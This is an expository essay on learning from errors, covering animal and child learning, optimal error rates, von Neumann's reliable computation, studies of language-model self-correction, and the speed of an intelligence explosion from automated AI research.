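A later experiment by Karn and Munn, described in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026), helps to separate these explanations. Some rats explored an empty maze until they reached the place where food would later be, while others explored for as long but left from wherever they happened to be. The rats that had finished at the future food site learned fastest once food was added. The others still learned faster than rats that hadn't explored, so escaping at the future food site can't be the whole explanation.

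Menezes and colleagues' own model learns a maze by correcting its predictions about which places an animal will visit. For each pair of places, it estimates how often an animal at one will soon visit the other, giving less weight to later visits. Suppose the estimate for getting from A to B is 0, and the animal then steps from A to B. If a visit one step ahead counts as 0.9, the error is 0.9. If the model corrects half the error on each trip, the estimate rises to 0.45 after the first trip and 0.675 after the second. If food worth 5 then appears at B, the model multiplies 5 by 0.675 and immediately values heading from A to B at about 3.4. In simulations, a program that had explored for 50 unrewarded trials found the reward sooner than one that had been rewarded from its first trial.

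Latent learning, which happens without any reward, can work by correcting prediction errors, but it could also work by counting. A rat that remembers going from A to B on three trips out of four has the same information as one that corrected its estimate after each trip, and we can't tell from its behaviour in the maze which method it used.

### Children whose parents don't correct their grammar

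In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied recordings of three young children talking with their parents. The parents seldom objected to bad grammar, but they did object to false statements. When a girl said of her mother, "He a girl", her mother agreed. When a boy said, in a grammatical sentence, that a Walt Disney programme was on television on Tuesday, his mother corrected him because it was on a different day.

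Parents do give some hints. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found in 1984 that mothers of two-year-olds repeated ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones, though they repeated many of both. Gary Marcus calculated in 1993 that with feedback this unreliable, a child might have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to find out whether it was grammatical.

#### What correct examples can't teach

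E. Mark Gold had proved in 1967 that correct examples alone are sometimes not enough. Imagine a family of languages that differ only in how often a speaker may say "very" before "cold". Language 1 allows one "very", Language 2 allows one or two, and so on. One further language, Unlimited, allows any number. A learner hears only permitted phrases and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right guess. No learner can succeed with the whole family:

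1. A speaker repeats "very cold" until the learner guesses Language 1.
2. The speaker adds "very very cold" and keeps using both phrases until the learner guesses Language 2, then adds a third "very", and so on.
3. If the learner gets stuck at some point, it has failed to learn that language. If it never gets stuck, the speaker eventually uses every phrase in Unlimited, while the learner keeps changing its mind.

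The difficulty is with guesses that allow too many sentences. Someone who guesses Language 1 will find out her mistake when she hears a second "very", but if she guesses Unlimited when the answer is Language 2, she will never hear a sentence that contradicts her. Being told "you can't say that" once would be enough to show her the mistake. Gold's theorem therefore supports part of the case for error correction, since it describes something that nobody can learn reliably when no evidence contradicts a wrong guess.

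Children do learn to speak, however. According to Johnson (2004), many people concluded that something must stop children from making guesses that only a correction could fix, and that children must be born with this constraint because they don't seem to learn it.

That conclusion goes too far, because Gold let the speaker choose phrases in any order, however misleading. Suppose instead that speakers of Unlimited use three or more "very"s in one phrase out of ten. A learner who hears a hundred phrases without a third "very" can be fairly sure that the language isn't Unlimited, because the chance of its speakers producing a hundred such phrases in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. James Horning showed in 1969 that, for a large class of grammars, learners who use probabilities in this way can learn without corrections.

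#### An error signal in every sentence

A child who tries to predict the next word could get much the same benefit. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that her father will say "mouses" and a 20% chance that he will say "mice". He says "mice", and she raises its probability to 30%. That leaves 70% for the alternatives instead of 80%, so if they all shrink in proportion, "mouses" falls to about 61%. Nobody told her that "mouses" was wrong, and she may never have said it.

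Language models show that grammar can be learned from text in which almost no sentences are marked as ungrammatical, although the models read far more words than a child hears. Their success doesn't show whether children learn grammar this way.

### When a hidden error explains something

In all three cases the learner might have had an expectation that failed, but the same could be said of nearly any case of learning, because hardly anyone predicts anything exactly. Someone who reads that Canberra is the capital of Australia didn't predict that exact sentence. If that counts as an error, then "learning requires errors" means only that learning requires new information, which is uncontroversial.

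The claim that all learning needs a prediction error is more interesting if researchers could find that the error was missing. In blocking experiments, rats learned little when there was no error, and an artificial error restored the learning. This was a risky prediction of the theory, and it was correct. In latent inhibition experiments, however, animals learned from a tone when nothing followed it, even though they had expected nothing to follow. The claim is therefore testable and probably false. A defender can save it by calling any new information an error, but the claim then loses most of its original meaning.

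### Why a wrong guess can help

Mistakes can be useful even if they aren't necessary. Metcalfe (2024) recounts that B. F. Skinner and Albert Bandura expected mistakes to become entrenched, but that experiments have mostly found they don't, as long as people get feedback.

In experiments by Nate Kornell, Matthew Hays and Robert Bjork (2009), people saw a word such as "whale", had eight seconds to guess which word went with it, and then saw the answer, "mammal", for five seconds. They studied other pairs for the full thirteen seconds without guessing. They later remembered more of the answers they had first guessed wrong than of those they had only studied. Huelser and Metcalfe (2012) found this benefit with related words but not with unrelated ones, so a wrong guess may help by bringing related ideas to mind. People also learned many pairs without making a mistake, just by studying them.

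Janet Metcalfe's review *Learning from errors* (2017) reports that people correct confident mistakes more readily than hesitant ones. Someone who was sure that Sydney was the capital of Australia is more likely to remember "Canberra" than someone who only guessed Sydney. *“A” for Effort* (2019) found the same in about 140 people. Surprise may make people pay more attention to the answer, but confident people also tend to know more about the subject.

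This sort of correction doesn't always bring people closer to the truth. In *Memory and truth* (2019), experimenters sometimes followed a wrong answer with another wrong answer and presented it as correct. People tended to learn the new answer better when they had been more confident in their mistake, whether the new answer was true or false. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.26 for true answers and 0.40 for false ones. With only about two dozen people, the difference may be chance.

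To learn from a mistake, a person has to remember the correction. Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson (1994) gave people with severe memory loss clues such as "a five-letter word beginning with QU" (the answer was "quote"). They learned the answers better if they heard them immediately than if they guessed first. Someone who guessed wrong could later recall the guess without remembering that it was wrong.

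Mistakes also take up attention. Someone who misses a putt starts testing ideas about what went wrong, whereas someone who begins with very short putts can improve with less deliberate thought. *An examination of the cognitive and affective processes in errorless motor learning* (2025) cites a study in which mental fatigue didn't harm the performance of people who practised with few errors.

### How many mistakes are best?

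Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, calculated that some learners improve fastest when they get about 16% of answers wrong. In one of their examples, a viewer decides whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. The strength of the evidence is Δ, and random noise in her perception has a standard deviation σ. She answers wrongly when the noise outweighs the evidence. Learning reduces σ, and they calculated which Δ makes that reduction lower her error rate most.

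If the drift is obvious, she hardly ever errs, so there is little to improve. If almost no dots drift, she is guessing, and slightly sharper perception barely helps. For noise that follows a bell curve, the speed of learning is proportional to *x*e^(−*x*²/2), where *x* = Δ/σ. This is greatest at *x* = 1, when she is wrong 15.87% of the time. The same formula gives the cost of choosing another error rate:

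| Errors in training | Speed of learning, compared with the best |
|---|---|
| 2% | 41% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 16% | 100% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 0% |

The task has to get harder as the learner improves. If the difficulty stays the same, the errors dry up and learning nearly stops.

Wilson and colleagues assume a choice between two answers, a learner that adjusts itself in the direction that lowers its error rate fastest, and noise that shrinks with learning while its distribution keeps the same shape. With two other shapes, the best error rates are 18% and 25%. They tested the rule on simulated learners, including a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, but not on people or animals. They note that a Bayesian with a perfect memory would learn the same from a set of examples in any order, so it doesn't need to see them at the right moment.

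Even in these simulations, a learner can sometimes improve without giving a wrong answer. If the digit network should output 1 for an odd number and outputs 0.8, it has classified the digit correctly but still has an error of 0.2 to learn from.

#### Later tests

Later studies have found different best rates for different tasks.

- *Evidence of an optimal error rate for motor skill learning* (2023) adapted the theory to movement and found that people learned most at an error rate of about 30%, as the adapted theory predicted.
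- Van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a high success percentage interferes with reward-based motor learning*, asked 267 museum visitors to draw circles with a hidden hand. The target was twice their usual size, but they heard only whether each circle was a success. One group succeeded 49% of the time and ended up drawing circles 52% larger than at first. The other succeeded 72% of the time and reached only 40%, although it was no more motivated. The second group had a more lenient standard, which also made "success" less informative about the target.
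- Eglington and Pavlik (2020), in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, counted the time that mistakes take. In their simulations of vocabulary practice, a wrong answer cost four extra seconds of feedback, and the best policy was to practise words once the chance of recalling them fell below 94%. An earlier simulation that ignored time had put the best threshold at 40%.
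- *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derived a best rate of 50% for language models that learn from right-or-wrong marks on several attempts at a problem. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, the model has nothing to compare. By its formula, a model that errs 16% of the time learns only about 39% as fast as one that errs half the time.

The 85% rule is therefore a result about one kind of learner. The best error rate depends on what the learner can infer from the feedback and how much time it loses to each mistake.

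### What a learner can't do without

Terrace's pigeons could avoid mistakes because someone who already knew which colour brought food had arranged the lights. A pigeon that never pecks at green can't discover when green starts to bring food, and when Marsh and Johnson (1968) reversed the colours after this kind of training, the pigeons had trouble switching.

The claim that general intelligence requires the ability to correct errors survives, although not all learning requires making them. People and animals can learn particular things without a mistake when a teacher, a well-chosen set of examples or an inherited tendency keeps them from going wrong. But a general intelligence has to solve new problems, including ones nobody has prepared it for. Some of its guesses will be wrong, and they will stay wrong if it can't detect and revise them. A system that solved new problems across many domains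 with every source of information about its errors cut off would refute this claim, but none of the pigeons, rats or children comes close to doing that.

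## Whether AI systems can find and repair their own errors

AI systems allow a cleaner test than pigeons or children because researchers can control exactly what information a system gets about its errors. They can ask a language model to check its own work, tell it only that the work is wrong, or connect it to a program that finds the faulty line. The results also matter in practice because people now give these systems tasks with thousands of steps.

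### How small errors add up

Suppose a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. It will complete a 10-step task correctly about 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. If a check catches and repairs 90% of the errors, one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the system completes a 100-step task correctly about 90% of the time.

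One simple check is to do every step several times and take a majority vote. Here is what voting achieves on a task with a million steps, if each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent:

| Attempts per step | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance of completing a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically none |
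| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 71% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting among repeated attempts to get a language model through the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Each extra pair of attempts makes a wrong majority about thirty times less likely. The puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs, and the system made no mistakes.

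### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In a real machine, the part that counts the votes can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He treated error as "an essential part of the process", as important to a machine's design as its intended logic. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had noticed that animal brains carry out long computations reliably although their components are noisy, and guessed that machines could do the same.

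His method relies on a majority gate, a component that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs whichever value appears at least twice. Suppose each input is wrong with probability *a*, and the gate itself gives the opposite of the right output with probability ε. The chance of a wrong output is then

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*a*² − 2*a*³)

If the gates fail 1% of the time and the inputs are wrong 10% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Feeding three such outputs into another gate lowers the error rate to 1.4%, and after a few more rounds it settles just above 1%. But if the gates fail 20% of the time, the error rate rises from 10% to 22%, then 27%, then 31%, and approaches 50%, which is no better than chance. The error rate settles below 50% only if the gates fail less than one time in six.

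A useful machine also has to compute something between votes, which adds errors. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) recount in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* that von Neumann could show his method working only with components that failed less than about 0.73% of the time, or 1.07% with a different design. Later mathematicians raised the limit to one in six for circuits built from three-input gates in which each output feeds only one other gate. Below the limit, the number of parts needed to replace each original part grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size. Similarly, in the voting example, three attempts per step are enough to complete 100 steps 97% of the time, and a task 10,000 times as long needs only three times as many attempts per step.

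Von Neumann was still disappointed. His colleague Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann had needed to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

#### Can a mind get below the threshold?

The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving applies the result to minds in *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an essay on naml.us. He argues that people correct their errors unevenly, and in many areas too little to get below the threshold, so some mistakes last for decades. He suggests that an AI that designed itself could get all its parts below the threshold, and would then make almost no errors whenever it chose to make the effort.

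It is less clear what counts as an error in a thought than in a gate, because a thought often has no definite right output. Irving accepts this, but replies that recognising a bad thought is often much easier than having a good one, and that error correction can work wherever that is true. He also thinks a mind can correct too much and lose half-formed ideas before it has explored them. He proposes tolerating errors while exploring and removing them before important decisions.

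*Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) notes that von Neumann's proof needs the gates to fail independently. Irving doesn't discuss this requirement, which is a harder problem because a mind with a false belief will tend to make the same mistake every time. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, a majority vote among nine attempts will be wrong 73% of the time, and a vote among 99 will be wrong 98% of the time. Voting therefore corrects only occasional mistakes, and a mind also needs some way to notice that an answer it keeps giving is wrong.

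### When a second look helps

Self-correction is when a system revises its own output without outside information about whether that output was right. In doing so, it can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It then reviews all its answers and repairs 30% of the wrong ones, which adds 30 right answers. If it also spoils more than 30 of the original 900, its score falls.

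- If it spoils 2% of the right answers, it loses 18 and ends with 912.
- If it spoils 5% of them, it loses 45 and ends with 885.

In general, a review helps if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *p*γ

where *p* is the initial accuracy, *c* is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and γ is the share of right answers it spoils. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out how quickly this gets harder as models improve. At 75% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 3 times the spoiling rate. At 95% it has to be more than 19 times as high, so a model that spoils over 1/19 of its right answers, about 5%, would lose ground even if it repaired every wrong one.

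Further rounds of review don't remove the problem. If the two rates stay the same, accuracy moves towards the point where repairs and losses balance, which is *c*/(*c* + γ). In the example, that is 94% if the model spoils 2% of its right answers and 86% if it spoils 5%. By contrast, suppose an external check, meaning a test outside the system that reports errors, tells the model which answers to leave alone. Then it spoils nothing, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives its accuracy after *t* rounds as

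1 − (1 − *c*)^*t* (1 − *p*)

If a system starts at 90% accuracy and repairs 30% of its remaining errors in each round, its accuracy rises to 93%, then 95%, and reaches 98% after five rounds. Accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as long as the repair rate stays at 30%, but in practice the rate probably falls because the system fixes the easiest errors first.

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school maths problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. Reitich calculates that it must have changed between 8 and 17 answers from right to wrong. When the experimenters let it revise only its wrong answers, the score rose to 195. A survey of the early research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that models succeeded when they had reliable outside feedback, but found little evidence that they could do so without it. Models have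 changed a great deal since then, but reviewing answers still raises a score only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones.

#### Help from another model

Advice from another model can also repair or spoil answers. Reitich gave Llama 3.2, a small model, Mistral's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral got Llama's solutions, it repaired 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. In another test, Llama revised 357 of its own programs that already worked. It broke 28 when revising alone and 100 when it also had material from Mistral.

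A low spoiling rate can also result from the order in which the answers are listed. Reitich had a third model pick the best of four answers to each of 200 problems, with the original answer listed first. It chose the original 79% of the time and spoiled under 2% of the right ones. When Reitich shuffled the list, the model still chose the first answer about two thirds of the time, but it picked the original only 28% of the time, close to chance. The spoiling rate rose to about 8%, so the model had kept right answers largely because they were listed first.

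### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions from six sets of tests, then review and revise their answers with no outside help. In one set, SAT, the model must find values for true-or-false variables that make a long formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them is easy. Another set, BBEH, contains many kinds of difficult reasoning puzzles.

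| Model | SAT, before → after review | BBEH multiple choice, before → after review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

On SAT, reviewing removed about two thirds of the errors on average. The tasks differed most clearly for Claude Haiku 4.5. On SAT it repaired about 74% of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones, while on the multiple-choice puzzles it repaired about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones.

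Models also tended to gain more on the kinds of BBEH puzzle whose answers were easier to verify (correlation 0.65). The worst case was Codenames, a game where a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words. There is no definite test of a good clue, and Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, which lowered its score.

These results support Irving's view that correction works when recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. They don't show that reviewing an answer is the best use of the extra computing, because Stav and colleagues didn't compare it with generating several answers and choosing the most common one.

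#### Do better models correct themselves less well?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors. Three older models each tried 500 school maths problems, then reviewed only the ones they had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right at first but repaired only 5 of its 30 errors, or 17%. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and repaired 27% of its errors, while Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and repaired 29%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the question rather than slipping in the arithmetic.

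This would be unsurprising, because someone who fails only the hardest questions in an exam has harder mistakes to fix than someone who fails half of them. But with only 30 errors from the strongest model, its true repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, so the evidence about depth is weak.

There is stronger evidence that a model must rarely change right answers to wrong ones for self-review to help. DeepSeek-Chat had 470 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones, so reviewing every answer would have lowered its score if it had spoiled more than about 1% of the right ones. GPT-3.5 could have spoiled over 13% of its right answers before review lowered its score.

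Li also found that noticing an error and repairing it are different abilities. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and repaired 29%, presumably because it sometimes got the problem right on a second try without noticing the mistake. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed small models the right answer alongside their own faulty reasoning. The models then wrote themselves a hint that didn't contain the answer, and tried again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, which suggests that learning the right answer wasn't enough for models of this size to find out what had gone wrong. Longer hints tended to help less.

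### Error signals that don't reach the answer

A language model can contain information about an error and still not act on it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions, then asked it to judge each answer and answer again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always chose its most probable answer, so the gain can't have come from another random guess. But it judged its answers too leniently, endorsing 68% of the wrong ones along with 98% of the right ones.

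The model must have had some way to judge an answer other than the process that produced it. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to someone who can't recall a name but can tell that a suggested name is wrong. They looked for this judgement in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just after the answer. A simple statistical test on these numbers could predict whether the model would go on to reject a wrong answer, and its predictions were much better than those based on the confidence the model expressed in words.

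The activations also carried a little information about which errors the model could fix. Given two wrong answers that the model had changed, one successfully and one not, the test picked out the successful change about 61% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the model's stated confidence and similar outward signs did no better than that. This weak signal suggests that the model had more information available than it used.

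In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen models were on average 64.5% less successful at reaching the right answer when the mistake was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this gap. So the models had the knowledge to correct the mistake, but were less likely to use it when the mistake appeared to be their own.

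Tsui traces the gap to training data. People who write example answers for models usually write polished ones, so the training data seldom includes a writer making a mistake and correcting it. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, learn from text full of such corrections, and they showed little or no gap. But the large figure applies only to planted mistakes. When Tsui gave models their own real mistakes, presented as a user's, they caught only 4% to 11%.

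### Invented mistakes and real ones

An obvious way to teach a model self-correction is to show it many mistakes followed by corrections. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training examples contained invented mistakes, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step.

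The training barely improved the models' multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten percentage points for two models and not at all for the third. The models had learned to spot the invented mistakes but seldom spotted natural ones. On Sudoku, one model, Qwen2.5, recognised 94% of invented mistakes but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural mistakes but corrected only 40% of them. In a quarter of the failures, it repeated the wrong step.

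The invented mistakes were realistic enough that, on multiplication, at least 95% of the natural ones also turned up when Wu and colleagues generated enough invented ones. The problem is probably where the invented mistakes occurred. An invented mistake falls at a random step, usually one the model would have got right, so it looks out of place. A natural mistake falls where the model gave the wrong step the highest probability, so it doesn't stand out. A model can therefore learn to detect steps it would never have written and still not learn to detect errors in its own work.

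Wu and colleagues borrowed the method from self-driving cars. A car trained only on good driving drifted towards the edge of its lane, and engineers fixed this by training it on artificially shifted camera views. A car half a metre too far left needs the same correction however it got there, but a wrong line in a calculation may come from a misunderstanding that is still present when the model tries to correct the line.

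Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using the model's own mistakes:

1. The model attempts a problem many times and writes out its working.
2. A check marks each final answer right or wrong.
3. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, including any point where the model doubted a step and went back.

The model therefore practises recovering from its own mistakes. When it stops making one kind, it practises on the kinds that remain. Wu and colleagues didn't train a model this way for comparison, but their results help explain why reinforcement learning has been so much more successful at producing self-correction.

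A reasoning model may correct itself without using an external check, but it had outside help in training, where it learned to do so from millions of answers that an external check had marked. Similarly, a mathematician who finds a mistake in her own proof once had teachers who marked her homework.

### Proof checkers and answer keys

The strongest external check in use is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it reports where any step fails.

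A strict proof checker such as Lean matters most when a system is usually wrong. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. A checker that wrongly accepted 1% of bad proofs would let through about ten of them for every good one, so about 9% of the accepted proofs would be right. Lean accepts practically no bad proofs, so a mathematician can trust a proof that passes, however many failed before it.

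An early success came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Only five human contestants solved the hardest of these. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which had also checked its attempts while it trained by reinforcement learning on millions of other problems.

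People had first translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. The translations also had to be correct, because a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, and the usual check is an answer key written by experts, who make mistakes too. Suppose a key to 1,000 questions has 20 wrong answers, and a model's errors are unrelated to them. If the model is right 70% of the time, it will be right where the key is wrong on about 14 questions, and wrong where the key is right on about 294. If the model is right 98% of the time, both numbers are about 20.

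An external check is only as reliable as whoever made it. If a laboratory used an answer key that contains experts' mistakes for reinforcement learning, it would reward the model for reproducing those mistakes. Once a model is about as reliable as its examiners, you can no longer tell from a mismatch which of them is wrong, and each can be used to check the other.

### Deutsch's claims against AI's record

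Deutsch has long held that AI systems like these create no explanatory knowledge, and that generality comes all at once, in a "jump to universality". AI's record so far is relevant to both claims.

A critic of Deutsch can argue that the first claim is now false. Nobody had shown AlphaProof the proofs it found, so it must have created them. Proofs are also very hard to vary, since changing a step usually breaks them. And a model that finds and repairs its own wrong answers is criticising ideas, which Popper considered half of science.

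Deutsch's defenders can reply that a proof needn't explain anything. Adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square number: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A drawing shows why, because adding an L-shaped border to a square of dots makes the next larger square, and each border contains the next odd number of dots. A page of algebra could prove the same fact without showing why it is true, and Lean would still accept it. In the defenders' view, a system searching for a proof that Lean will accept is like a chess program searching for checkmate, because people supplied both the problem and the standard of success.

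The reply works for an unreadable proof, but it would be less convincing if a model found the faulty step in an argument and showed why it failed. That looks like an explanation by Deutsch's own standard. To deny this, his defenders would have to say that explanatory knowledge counts only if its creator also chose the problem. AI's record so far is much weaker evidence against that narrower claim, but the claim is more about motivation than explanation.

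The record also seems to count against the second claim, that generality comes all at once. Models have become better at correcting themselves gradually and unevenly, and the same model can be excellent on SAT and very poor at multiple-choice puzzles. If the claim were true, one might expect a system either to have a general ability to find its mistakes or to lack it.

A defender can answer that the jump hasn't happened yet, and that none of these gains is a step towards it. Bakshi also denies that better benchmark scores show a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, but for a different reason. He thinks the requirements are independent, so progress on one doesn't bring the rest. If he is right, a system could acquire them one at a time, which fits poorly with the idea of a single jump.

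Von Neumann's result shows why it is hard to settle this by watching for a leap. If the failure rate of his gates fell steadily from 20% to 10%, very long computations would become possible as the rate passed one in six. A language model could improve in the same way. If its uncorrected errors fell from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, its chance of completing a 1,000-step task would rise from 1 in 23,000 to 37%. Someone who tested it only on long tasks might conclude that it had suddenly acquired a new kind of mind, even though it was the same process with a tenth as many errors per step.

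## Whether faster thinking makes a mind more capable

A system that makes fewer errors per step can complete longer tasks, and one that takes less time per step may be able to as well. A mind that ran a thousand times as fast, with no other change, would make its mistakes a thousand times sooner, but it could also find and fix them sooner. People disagree about whether the extra speed would make it more capable or only quicker.

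### Twenty thousand years in a week

In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that every invention and theory so far has had to pass through a human brain. He concluded that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. His 2014 book of the same title described a "speed superintelligence". Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines this as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.

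In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), the writer and podcaster Sam Harris asked Deutsch to imagine minds no cleverer than ours that think a million times as fast. In a week they would do 20,000 years of thinking. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, the laws of physics permit minds that think at least tens of thousands of times as fast as ours, never need to sleep, and can copy themselves.

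The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like five days at a million times human speed. A three-second pause before someone answered a question would seem to last over a month. According to *Superintelligence 5*, one of Bostrom's suggestions is that the mind might cope by being very small or living in a virtual world.

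In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment to give a reason to think that speed matters. If today's AI researchers thought ten times as slowly, progress would probably slow dramatically. It would be a strange coincidence if people already thought at exactly the speed beyond which thinking faster doesn't help.

History suggests that other things matter more than thinking speed. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The doubling time fell by a factor of nearly 17,000 as the population grew and people had better ideas, although their neurons presumably fired no faster.

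### When each doubling comes sooner

Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996 argued that increases in computer speed could lead to further increases. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AI programs as good as those engineers take over the research. The programs run on the computers they are improving, so each increase in speed would also speed up their research.

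1. The programs double the speed of computers in two years.
2. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one calendar year.
3. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on.

The intervals add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. After ten doublings, the programs think 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and all the remaining doublings happen within the next day and a half.

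Hutter accepts that physics will probably prevent speed from becoming infinite, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the result could still be spectacular.

A more serious problem is that the argument assumes all of the research speeds up. Deutsch told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that an AI would need experiments to improve its own hardware, and that these take time however fast it thinks. Suppose a tenth of the original two years is spent on experiments and construction that nobody can speed up. The intervals between doublings are then 2 years, 1.1 years and 0.65 years, and they never fall below 0.2 years, or 73 days. Speed would never become infinite, but it would eventually double about five times a year, a 32-fold annual increase. The objection therefore refutes the four-year figure but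 doesn't show that progress would be slow.

#### Doubling the software

Chan and colleagues consider only software improvements, which involve much less waiting than hardware. A new chip can take years to reach a data centre, but a company can put an improved AI program back to work on AI research almost immediately. If the program becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast. Part of this loop already exists. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

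Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Chan and colleagues use a number *r*, the returns to research effort, to describe whether efficiency gains outpace this growing difficulty. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows the simplest version of this model, in which twice the workforce does twice the work and the first doubling takes a year.

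| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for all the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.5 | 200% | no limit |
| 2 times | 1 | 100% | no limit |
| 1.78 times | 1.2 | 89% | 9.2 years |
| 1.44 times | 1.9 | 72% | 3.6 years |
| the same | infinite | 50% | 2 years |

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky's argument belongs in the bottom row, because they assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

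There may well be other obstacles. The estimates of *r* are very uncertain, and testing a new idea may take more computing as models grow. Large numbers of AI researchers might also duplicate each other's work, which is a reason to prefer faster researchers to more of them. If one idea depends on another, someone must have the first before anyone can have the second. Ten people would still have to wait for the first idea, but one person who thinks ten times as fast can have both sooner.

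These arguments are about how quickly speed could grow. They depend on the assumption that a faster researcher gets more done, which is reasonable for someone who already knows how to do research. They don't show that speed could give a mind the ability to do research if it lacked it. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that the difference isn't just speed in either case.

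### Speeding up the thinker or the world

Hutter also asks what happens when different things speed up.

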